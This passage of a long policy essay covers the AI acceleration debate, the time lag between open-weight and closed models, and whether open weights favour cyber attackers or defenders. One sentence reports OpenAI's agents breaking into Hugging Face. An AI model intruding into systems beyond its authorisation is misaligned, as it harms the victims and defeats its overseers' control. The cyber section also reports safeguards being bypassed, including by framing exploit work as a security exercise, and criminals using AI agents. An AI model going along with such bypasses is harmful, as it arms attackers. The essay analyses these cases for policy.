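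If waiting doesn't reduce the risk at all, the calculation favours faster development, however much weight future people are given. That could happen if researchers learn little until they have a more capable system to study, or if a careful lab's pause lets a careless one overtake it.

Bostrom gives a much higher figure. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching then increases life expectancy if

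(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. But these limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Even MIRI's treaty is meant to end eventually.

When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, the best delay is usually under ten years, but longer if the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. For many of the parameter settings he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because researchers make the fastest safety progress once they have the system. The best date is earlier for the old and the sick than for the young and healthy. His analysis counts only people alive now. He notes that his 2003 paper, which counted future people, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they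 reduced the risk of extinction. Counting only people alive now is the moral view most favourable to speed, and even on that view he often recommends a pause, though he warns that a badly run one could do more harm than good.

### Central control and Buterin's alternative

Andreessen thinks institutions that face no competition stop caring about the people they serve. Naked Capitalism's *Why Are Our Tech Overlords Who Promise Utopia So Eager to Build* (2025) quotes his motto for them, "We don't care, because we don't have to." Verdon adds that a hierarchy has no defence if the people at the top are corrupt. This is a serious objection to the council that would run MIRI's treaty.

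But faster development could also concentrate power, as Buterin explained to 80,000 Hours in 2024. Suppose one lab leads another by 10 to 9 in capability. If both grow at the same steady rate, the second lab will be at 90 when the first reaches 100. If better AI also speeds up AI research, so that each lab's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability, the second lab will be at only about 47. A sudden discovery could leave it even further behind. The claim that competition will prevent a monopoly is therefore weakest if AI greatly speeds up its own development, as those who expect AGI soon believe.

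Buterin wants to speed up defensive technology first. In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", he drew a person with a bear behind them and a fork in the road ahead, who will die if they stand still or take the wrong road. He thinks delaying most technology is very harmful, and points out that Germany was a better place to live in 1955 than in 1930, despite the war. AI may be different, because it could be more like a new species that replaces a weaker one than like the printing press.

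In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) calls his position d/acc and sums it up as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". Vaccines and secure software are good examples of defensive technology, since they protect people without giving anyone much power over others. The idea has attracted some money. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, set up a programme for defensive companies, with an option to invest $250,000 in each.

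Buterin would also accept some limits on AI. He would first make those who use, deploy and develop AI liable for the harm it does. If that were not enough, he would support "a global 'soft pause' button on industrial-scale hardware", according to Bitcoinist. This resembles the chip controls in MIRI's treaty, though he imagines a pause rather than a decades-long halt. Somebody would have to control the button, and Buterin objects to plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power", as Unchained reports. In April 2026, he and Verdon debated in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

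Defences also take time to build and install, so they have a much better chance of keeping up if AGI is twenty years away than if it is two. With only two years, Buterin's plan probably needs something like the soft pause to work.

### Dean Ball's argument that open weights slow progress

Accelerationists don't agree on how close AGI is, or on whether the term is useful. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both said within three days of each other in July 2026 that we are already in the singularity, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. The word usually means the point at which AI progress drives further AI progress and becomes too fast to predict. But Altman has also dismissed "AGI" as a marketing term. Andreessen's argument that AI can save lives doesn't depend on AGI, since AI could prevent many car crashes without being able to do every office job.

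Most accelerationists support open weights. Mowshowitz quotes Sriram Krishnan's claim that such models are "how the U.S. wins on AI", and notes that David Sacks defended the open-weights letter. Dean Ball disagrees. He helped to draft the Trump administration's AI action plan and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". His argument goes roughly like this:

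1. A lab has to spend billions on a frontier model before the model earns anything.
2. The lab makes most of that money back in the few months before competitors catch up. Ball had described this window in June, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), when he objected to government delays.
3. Once an open-weight model is about as good, any hosting company can sell access to it, and prices fall.
4. If open models catch up faster, each frontier model earns less, so investors pay for fewer data centres and training runs.
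5. The frontier therefore advances more slowly. In the end, perhaps only governments will pay for it, which Ball calls "full AI communism".

Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1.5 billion a month while it is ahead and $0.1 billion a month afterwards. With an eight-month lead, it earns $12.4 billion in its first year. With a four-month lead it earns $6.8 billion, and with a three-month lead it earns $5.4 billion, less than it cost to develop. These figures are invented, but they show how a small change in the lead could decide whether a lab trains its next model.

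Ball accepts that open models help AI to spread. According to Chizhik (2026), in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, his claim is about how fast the best models improve. One critic, Neil Chilson, replied that applying AI to real problems is acceleration too. They disagree partly about what "acceleration" means, and both could be right. Ball's employer sells closed models, and Epic Games' chief executive, Tim Sweeney, compared him to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand.

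Stout (2026) gives the best answer in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Linux, a free operating system, does much of what Windows and macOS do, yet it did not end investment in computing. It became the basis of Android and much of the cloud industry, and companies made money from the products and services around it. Cheap models could similarly increase demand for chips, data centres and applications, which would give the companies selling them a reason to pay for better models.

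Stout also says Ball cannot claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will destroy the incentive to reach it. But the two claims are compatible, because a product can be very valuable to customers and still be a poor investment if rivals can copy it within months. This is the usual argument for patents. Linux is also an imperfect precedent because its contributors never had to raise billions of dollars for each new version.

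So far, investment hasn't collapsed. In spring 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 61% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. That summer, Nvidia was still in talks to guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio that could cost more than $500 billion. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, and investors may be slow to react, but any effect of open models on investment has evidently been too small to stop the boom. Ball's argument also depends on how soon open models catch up, so it is not a reason to withhold the weights of a model that has already lost its lead.

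### China, Trump and Altman's change of tone

One argument for faster development is that a slowdown in America would let China take the lead and set the terms on which everyone else uses AI. This is a good objection to the United States slowing down alone, but a poor one to an agreement that inspectors could enforce in both countries. It also assumes that the leading country could control the AI it built.

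The economic stakes make it harder for any American government to slow AI development. Roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios. On 14 September 2026 President Trump called fears about AI safety a hoax and said regulation could bankrupt the industry. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails* that Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

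Between September and November, Trump began to admit that AI carried risks, but he became no more willing to regulate it. On 19 September he still spoke of a hoax, but announced an "AI Force" that would use existing criminal law to look for bad behaviour, according to Earle (2026), in *Trump announces creation of ‘AI Force’*. On 4 October he put the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge of the force, now called the "Super Intelligence Force", the Washington Examiner reported that month. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

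Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading proponent of acceleration, had changed his tone earlier. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused its model training. Later that month, Altman told reporters in Washington that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration" but had discussed with the White House the need to "pace" AI as models become more capable. He told a podcast that society might need time to "harden" against the new abilities. This is close to Buterin's position, since the aim of slowing down would be to let defences catch up.

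## How far open models trail closed ones, and whether they can keep up

Ball's argument, the treaty plans and the case for closed models all depend on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two to ten months, mainly because they use different methods, especially different tests. Open developers have stayed this close with far less computing power than the leading labs. They will probably stay close in programming, where training data is plentiful, but may fall behind in work that needs private data.

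### How to measure the lag

To calculate the lag, take an open model's score on some test, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and subtract the dates:

lag = date the open model's weights came out − release date of the first closed model to match its score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so by then the lag had grown to 93 days.

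A figure from release day therefore catches the lag at its smallest. Epoch AI works out the lag for every day of a period and takes the average. If each new open leader is two months behind when it comes out, and a new one comes out every four months, the lag grows from two months to six between releases, and

average lag = lag on release day + half the time between releases = 2 + 2 = 4 months

So Raschka's 64 days is compatible with Epoch AI's average of four months for January to May 2026.

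Epoch AI's rule for catching up is also generous. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark data many times and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model wins in at least 5% of the samples. When it required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, which is a little over six months of progress because the index was rising by about 15 points a year.

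### Why the estimates differ

Two government bodies have also estimated the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of abilities. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fitted a trend to METR's time horizons in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Another analysis compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks.

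| Estimate | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall index | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Many abilities, one open model | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall index | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks | 2026 | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Same analysis | 2026 | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
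| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall index | 2 months on release day, 3 a month later |

The measured lag depends most on whether a test's questions are public or private. The analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50%, and an open model passing the same score. This lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Developers can train on published questions or close imitations of them, and open developers seem to do this more. Epoch AI's index relies on tests with plenty of public results, so Epoch AI warns that the index may understate the lag.

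Testing conditions may explain part of the difference. Testers often run the open models through other hosting companies to keep private questions away from Chinese developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed labs have also had some access to a few of the supposedly private tests.

The lag also depends on the skill. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A long attack requires a model to keep to a plan and recover from mistakes. AISI trusts the simulation result less than the short-task result because it has fewer such simulations. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old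 model at hacking, but judged its overall ability to be about equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

CAISI's eight-month estimate covers a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, while Epoch AI's average tracks the best open model on each day. Together, the estimates suggest that open models trail closed ones by three to six months on familiar kinds of test and by six to ten months on unfamiliar ones, which are closer to most real work.

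### Whether the lag is shrinking

Some evidence suggests that open developers are catching up faster. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed leader of each. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models. In the era of models that work as agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but three eras are a small sample, and the drop from 8.5 months to six is much less than half.

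Their description of a cycle is more useful than the trend. A closed lab pulls ahead with an advance, then other developers work out what it did and catch up. The lag will look short late in the cycle, but the next big advance could lengthen it.

Other measurements differ on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Epoch AI's figure for the average lag also rose, from three months to four. But AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months.

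Extrapolating to the day when open models draw level is even less reliable. Mozilla's fit has open models' time horizons doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5, with the closed horizon 1.74 times as long. Open models would then catch up in

log2(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

or around August 2027. But by METR's November update the frontier was doubling every 3.6 months, and at that pace open models would slowly lose ground. Dborin, in *Prediction*, expected an open model at the frontier on 3 December 2026, which happens to be the day on which Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

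The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. A four-month lag equals 5 points on Epoch AI's index if the frontier rises by 15 points a year, but 10 points if it rises by 30. If AI is now speeding up research at the leading labs, open developers would have to speed up too to stay four months behind.

### Models that labs keep to themselves

Every estimate starts the clock when a closed model becomes available to customers, but the lab has had the model for longer than that. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which was 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The full delay is therefore

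time from first closed model to open equivalent = time inside the lab + measured lag

If a lab holds a model for four months before releasing it, and the lag measured from release is four months, open developers are eight months behind what the lab can do.

Cloutier and colleagues point out that such delays are not new, so the delays don't explain why the measured lag fell between eras. But a longer delay would shorten the measured lag without open developers getting any faster. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis for labs to submit models to a testing body up to 30 days before release. If labs postponed their releases by a month to do this and open developers kept to their own schedule, the measured lag would fall by a month.

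### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

How far the open model Kimi K3 trails closed ones depends on the test. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and it usually matched or slightly trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the benchmarks Moonshot reported. In one demonstration, it designed a small chip during a 48-hour run without human help. It also wrote a compiler to turn code into instructions for AI chips, and this compiler matched or beat standard compilers on the tests Moonshot used. These are early signs that open models can help with AI research, though Moonshot did not say it had used the compiler to train anything.

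Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its general ability. He co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, but people with less at stake report something similar. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, even though K3 scored higher on the tests they chose.

K3 was much weaker at hacking. In the simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The best American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 did better on a second test, a set of long hacking scenarios described in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model could solve any of them. Closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and K3 did so that summer.

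K3.1 Pro removed much of this weakness. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 came out in June and K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a lag of about five months, which is within the range AISI had estimated in July.

### Keeping up with fewer chips

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers of open models, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

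If ability depended only on spending on computing, a company with a tenth of Anthropic's budget would be where Anthropic was

12 × log(10) / log(4) ≈ 20 months

earlier. The measured lag is far shorter, so open developers must be getting more from each chip. Epoch AI's estimates of training runs show the same thing. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, while OpenAI used perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, or eleven times as many. K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored within two points of GPT-5. Algorithms that improve threefold a year would save a factor of 1.7 in that time, which leaves a factor of nearly seven to explain. (The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so the true factor could be a good deal smaller.)

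Followers save money because they don't have to pay for all the failed experiments that showed the leader what works. They can also reuse their own earlier models. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.AI as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The company kept the base model it had trained for GLM-5.2, so it didn't have to pay to pre-train a new one.

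Training material also gets cheaper with time. Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are simulated tasks that can be scored automatically. The leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers buy them later at a steep discount, as Lambert explains in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026).

These savings may not be enough if the difference in computing keeps growing. If a follower's computing budget doubles each year while the leader's quadruples, a tenfold difference becomes fortyfold in two years. By the calculation above, the follower's budget goes from 20 months behind to 32. To stay six months behind in ability, the follower would have to find another year's worth of savings.

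Export controls on chips are meant to have this effect on Chinese developers, but it is hard to tell how well they work. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, who had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the controls cover. If he is right, K3 is poor evidence of what a company can do without the best chips.

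### Distillation and private data

People disagree about how much of the saving comes from distillation. The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot did distil Fable, this could explain K3's uneven results, since training on answers about general knowledge and programming would do little to improve its hacking ability. But K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had instead focused on the skills most customers look for. Cloutier and colleagues think distillation is one reason no lab's methods stay secret for long.

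Nathan Lambert thinks distillation matters less than either Kratsios or Amodei suggests. He has helped build Ai2's open Olmo models and calls himself one of open models' biggest advocates. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) argues that models now improve mainly by attempting tasks themselves, so imitating a stronger model's answers helps less than it used to. He doubts that a crackdown on distillation would decide who is ahead. This is untested, because nobody has yet stopped distillation on a large scale.

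He sees private data as a bigger advantage for closed labs. When a programmer uses Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the company can learn which changes the programmer kept and which ones failed, and use this for reinforcement learning. Open developers can't see how people use downloaded copies of their models. Moonshot and Z.AI collect some data from their own paid services, but they can't learn from customers who run their models elsewhere.

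This matters less in programming, because GitHub holds huge amounts of public code and a program can test the results. Lambert expects open models to stay close there. Law, accounting and medicine have much less public data, and a program can rarely tell whether the work was good. Few tests cover these fields, so open models could be well behind in them without any of the usual estimates showing it.

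### Lambert's bets

In February 2026 Lambert thought that open models would most likely, by far, stay six to nine months behind closed ones. That summer, in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he was surprised that the closed labs had not already pulled away, given how much more computing power they had, but he still expected the American ones to pull clearly ahead. He thought that money would decide the race, and that Chinese open-weight companies would have trouble raising it, perhaps before the end of 2026. He expected this to affect their models three to nine months later.

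K3.1 Pro trailed closed models by 64 days on release day, the shortest lag among the models Raschka lists and shorter than Lambert's February forecast implied. This doesn't refute his bet about money, because if funding became scarce in December 2026, the effect would appear between March and September 2027. A lag that stayed under four months through the end of 2027 would count heavily against him.

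### Companies that stop publishing

Open models can also fall behind because their developers keep stronger models closed. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but withheld those of some stronger ones. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through a paid interface. Users of open models lost little when Alibaba withheld Qwen3-Max, because a smaller Qwen model whose weights it had published in July 2025 scored about the same. They would lose more if a company withheld a model much better than any it had published.

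Meta has moved both away from open models and back toward them. It launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, but by October *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) listed Muse beside Llama as an open-weight family. Mozilla's September edition mentions a major American lab that returned to open weights during the summer.

A company that is behind can gain attention and users by publishing its model's weights, but once it catches up, it could earn more by selling access instead. The gap between open and closed models may therefore stop shrinking once the best open developers no longer want to publish their weights.

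However, the lag depends only on the best model anyone publishes. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the lag on 3 December would have been at most 177 days, because two days earlier Amazon had published Ergo, which matched Claude Fable 5. If five strong open developers each had a 30% chance of closing their models within a year, and they decided independently, the chance that all five would do so would be 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. It would be much higher if they closed for a shared reason, such as a funding crisis or an export ban from Beijing.

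### When an open AGI would follow the first one

We can use these estimates to roughly predict how soon other people could run a model like the first AGI. Suppose a lab builds one in January 2029 and releases it in April, after three months of internal use. If open models lag the release by four to ten months, an open equivalent would arrive between August 2029 and February 2030, seven to thirteen months after the first AGI was built. The next table also covers the case where the lab waits seven months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

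| Time inside the lab | Open equivalent if the lag is 4 months | Open equivalent if the lag is 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 months after the first AGI | 13 months |
| 7 months | 11 months | 17 months |

The estimates in this table differ by ten months, while forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by twenty years. Most of the uncertainty about when open AGI will exist therefore comes from not knowing when the first AGI will. But a government that waits for the first AGI before deciding what to do about open weights may have only about half a year left to decide after learning that it exists.

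Several assumptions could fail:

- The lab releases the model. If it kept AGI for its own use, open developers could not distil it and would have to find their own way there. A thief who published the weights could cut the wait to almost nothing.
- The lag on tests applies to AGI. An average score can hide weak skills, while AGI needs nearly all of them. If open models were four months behind in programming and ten in legal work, open AGI would be at least ten months behind.
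- Someone still publishes at the frontier. By then governments may have banned it, or the companies may prefer to sell access.
- Open developers keep their present pace. They could pay to use the released AGI for their own research, which would shorten the wait. The lab would still be well ahead, since thirteen months of research at twice today's pace equals 26 months of progress.
- People have the hardware. Kimi K3's weights, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which cost about $1.1 million in 2025. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier within a year, but an AGI might not shrink so easily.

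## Whether open release helps attackers or defenders more

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers and defenders get the same tool. The marginal risk, the harm the release adds, depends on what attackers can already do, what more the model lets them do, and what defenders gain from it.

net harm = extra damage attackers do with the weights − extra damage defenders prevent with them

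Suppose hackers cause a group of hospitals $100 million of damage a year. With a new open-weight model they would cause $130 million, but the hospitals could use the same model to prevent $20 million of that. Publishing the weights would therefore cost the hospitals $10 million a year. If a closed model would already let them prevent $15 million, the open weights would prevent only $5 million more, and publishing them would cost the hospitals $25 million a year.

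Open weights help most when defenders can't get what they need from closed models. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face was in that position after OpenAI's agents broke into it, and that it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

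The balance differs between hacking and biology, largely because software is much quicker to repair than a population is to vaccinate.

### Attacks on six Firefox releases

When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the corrected code becomes public before users receive it. In the meantime, an attacker can study the correction, identify the flaw and exploit it. Until recently this took time and rare expertise. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave this task to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in August.

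GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.AI's own, stopped them.

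The $1,000 figure leaves out most of the cost. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early experiments and a realistic test environment, so a criminal starting from nothing would probably need far more than $1,000 for the first attack. The successes also weren't fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same second flaw, which Mozilla didn't know about. Epoch AI reported it and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make later attacks harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed, though Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on those too.

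*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) adds that after finding a way in, an attacker still has to get people to visit the page. That is true, but criminals already know how to attract visitors to malicious pages, whereas most of them lacked the skill that the model supplied.

A closed model had already done similar work. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 Windows fixes, even though the Windows source code is secret. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

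### Anthropic's report and its critics

On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they conceded that defenders can benefit too. Vonk (2026) sets out the main scores in *Open weights, no brakes*.

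| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

Chance could easily explain differences this small, so the two models performed about equally well on these tests. The first result is compatible with Epoch AI's failure against Chrome, because the JavaScript engine is only one part of the browser and an attacker has to get past other protections.

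On the second test, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, and Anthropic took this as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. A hundred tasks are too few to establish that, because a model with a true success rate of 2% would still score zero on about 13% of such tests. A less formal trial is more persuasive, in which one researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files.

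In *a year to fix security*, the software writer jyn mentions Anthropic's financial motive for warning people off open models but thinks the company is right. The measurements also have independent support. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI's own assessment, published twelve days earlier, found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI's study came a month later.

Lambert's criticism is about the damage rather than the scores. Earlier in the autumn he had argued that if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 was about as capable, its weights had been public for over a month, and little had visibly changed. He contrasted this with a prediction by Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals.

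By 30 October Lambert was less sure. People were calling the month "Black October" because so many critical flaws, including PHP2Shell, had come to light. He still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. A quiet month is good evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but attackers may still have gained a lot, since they need time to learn a new tool and victims often take months to notice a theft. Black October is just as hard to interpret, because many flaws come to light when defenders find them first.

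### Why repair is slower than discovery

AI has helped defenders find flaws. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing the model with defenders, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

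Those gains came from a closed model, so they don't show that defenders needed published weights. Both GLM-5.3 studies found previously unknown browser flaws, which the researchers reported, and this is a little evidence that open models can help defenders too. According to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Joshua Saxe, who led AI security at Meta, thinks AI has so far favoured defenders, but he also expects governments to retrain open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi as weapons.

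Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until maintainers write a fix and users install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet patched. Technical staff often have to test that a fix won't crash their systems, and installing it can mean taking those systems offline for a while.

Once a fix is public,

days exposed = days until the user installs the fix − days until an attack works

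Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to test and install fixes. If attackers need 20 days to build an attack, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the hospital is exposed for 28. The hospital could use the same AI, but that would help only if it sped up testing and installation. The hospital would have to install fixes within 12 days to get back to 10 days of exposure. A browser that updates itself every week would be exposed for much less time.

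Open release probably favours attackers in the months after a big jump in AI models' hacking ability. It may favour defenders later, once they have fixed most of the old flaws and learned to install updates faster, provided programmers don't add new flaws at the same rate.

This makes a head start valuable. Epoch AI estimated in October that open models trail closed ones at hacking by six to seven months, so a company that restricts a new closed model gives defenders roughly that long to prepare. Z.AI gave them a shorter head start by letting security partners use GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. But restriction cannot work for long, and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to accept this. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June warning from their cybersecurity agencies to mean that governments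 can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster.

### Misuse of closed models

Criminals misuse closed models too. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) describes an attacker who used Anthropic's coding tool to help break into 429 website administration panels and steal records from four Ukrainian organisations. Anthropic's filters evidently didn't prevent this. But the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests never worked against the company's protected Claude models. A closed model's safeguards can therefore stop many attackers, but not all.

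Counting known cases of misuse won't show whether open or closed models do more harm, because developers can search their logs for abuse of closed models but have no logs from people who run downloaded ones. Suppose investigators discover half of the attacks that use closed models but only a tenth of those that use open ones. If they know of 40 attacks that used closed models and 10 that used open ones, the true numbers are 80 and 100.

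People outside an investigation sometimes cannot tell which model the attackers used. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who targeted an estimated 62 organisations. People approved the AI's actions, so it sped up the criminals' work without replacing them.

CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* reports experts' warnings that low-level criminals, who couldn't launch serious attacks before, have the most to gain from widely available AI. A closed service's filters are most useful against these criminals. Open weights weaken that protection, because even criminals who can't alter a model themselves can download a version that someone else has altered. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that users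 of Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking.

### Biology

Vaccinating people against a new virus takes much longer than patching software. The first COVID-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses. AI can help defenders design vaccines, but they still have to run trials and build factories. An open release that helped attackers and defenders equally could therefore do far more net harm in biology than in software.

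It is much less clear how much a model helps a biological attacker. Researchers can let a model attack a real browser in isolation and see whether it succeeds, but they can't run the same kind of test with a pandemic. They mostly test the model's knowledge and planning instead, and a lack of these may not be what stops attackers. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observes that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

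In 2025, OpenAI trained and tested a deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss to assess part of the marginal risk of releasing the model. That version stayed below the "High" level of biological risk. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well. The release therefore added little to what an attacker could download elsewhere.

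OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, but the bigger problem with this reassurance is that the test is old. By August 2025 the closed companies had already become more cautious about their strongest models. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic had added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. If open models trail by four to ten months in biology, as they do elsewhere, they probably reached that level by mid-2026. The gpt-oss test is still a good example of how to examine a model, but its result can't show that a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro is safe.

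### Safeguards that last after release

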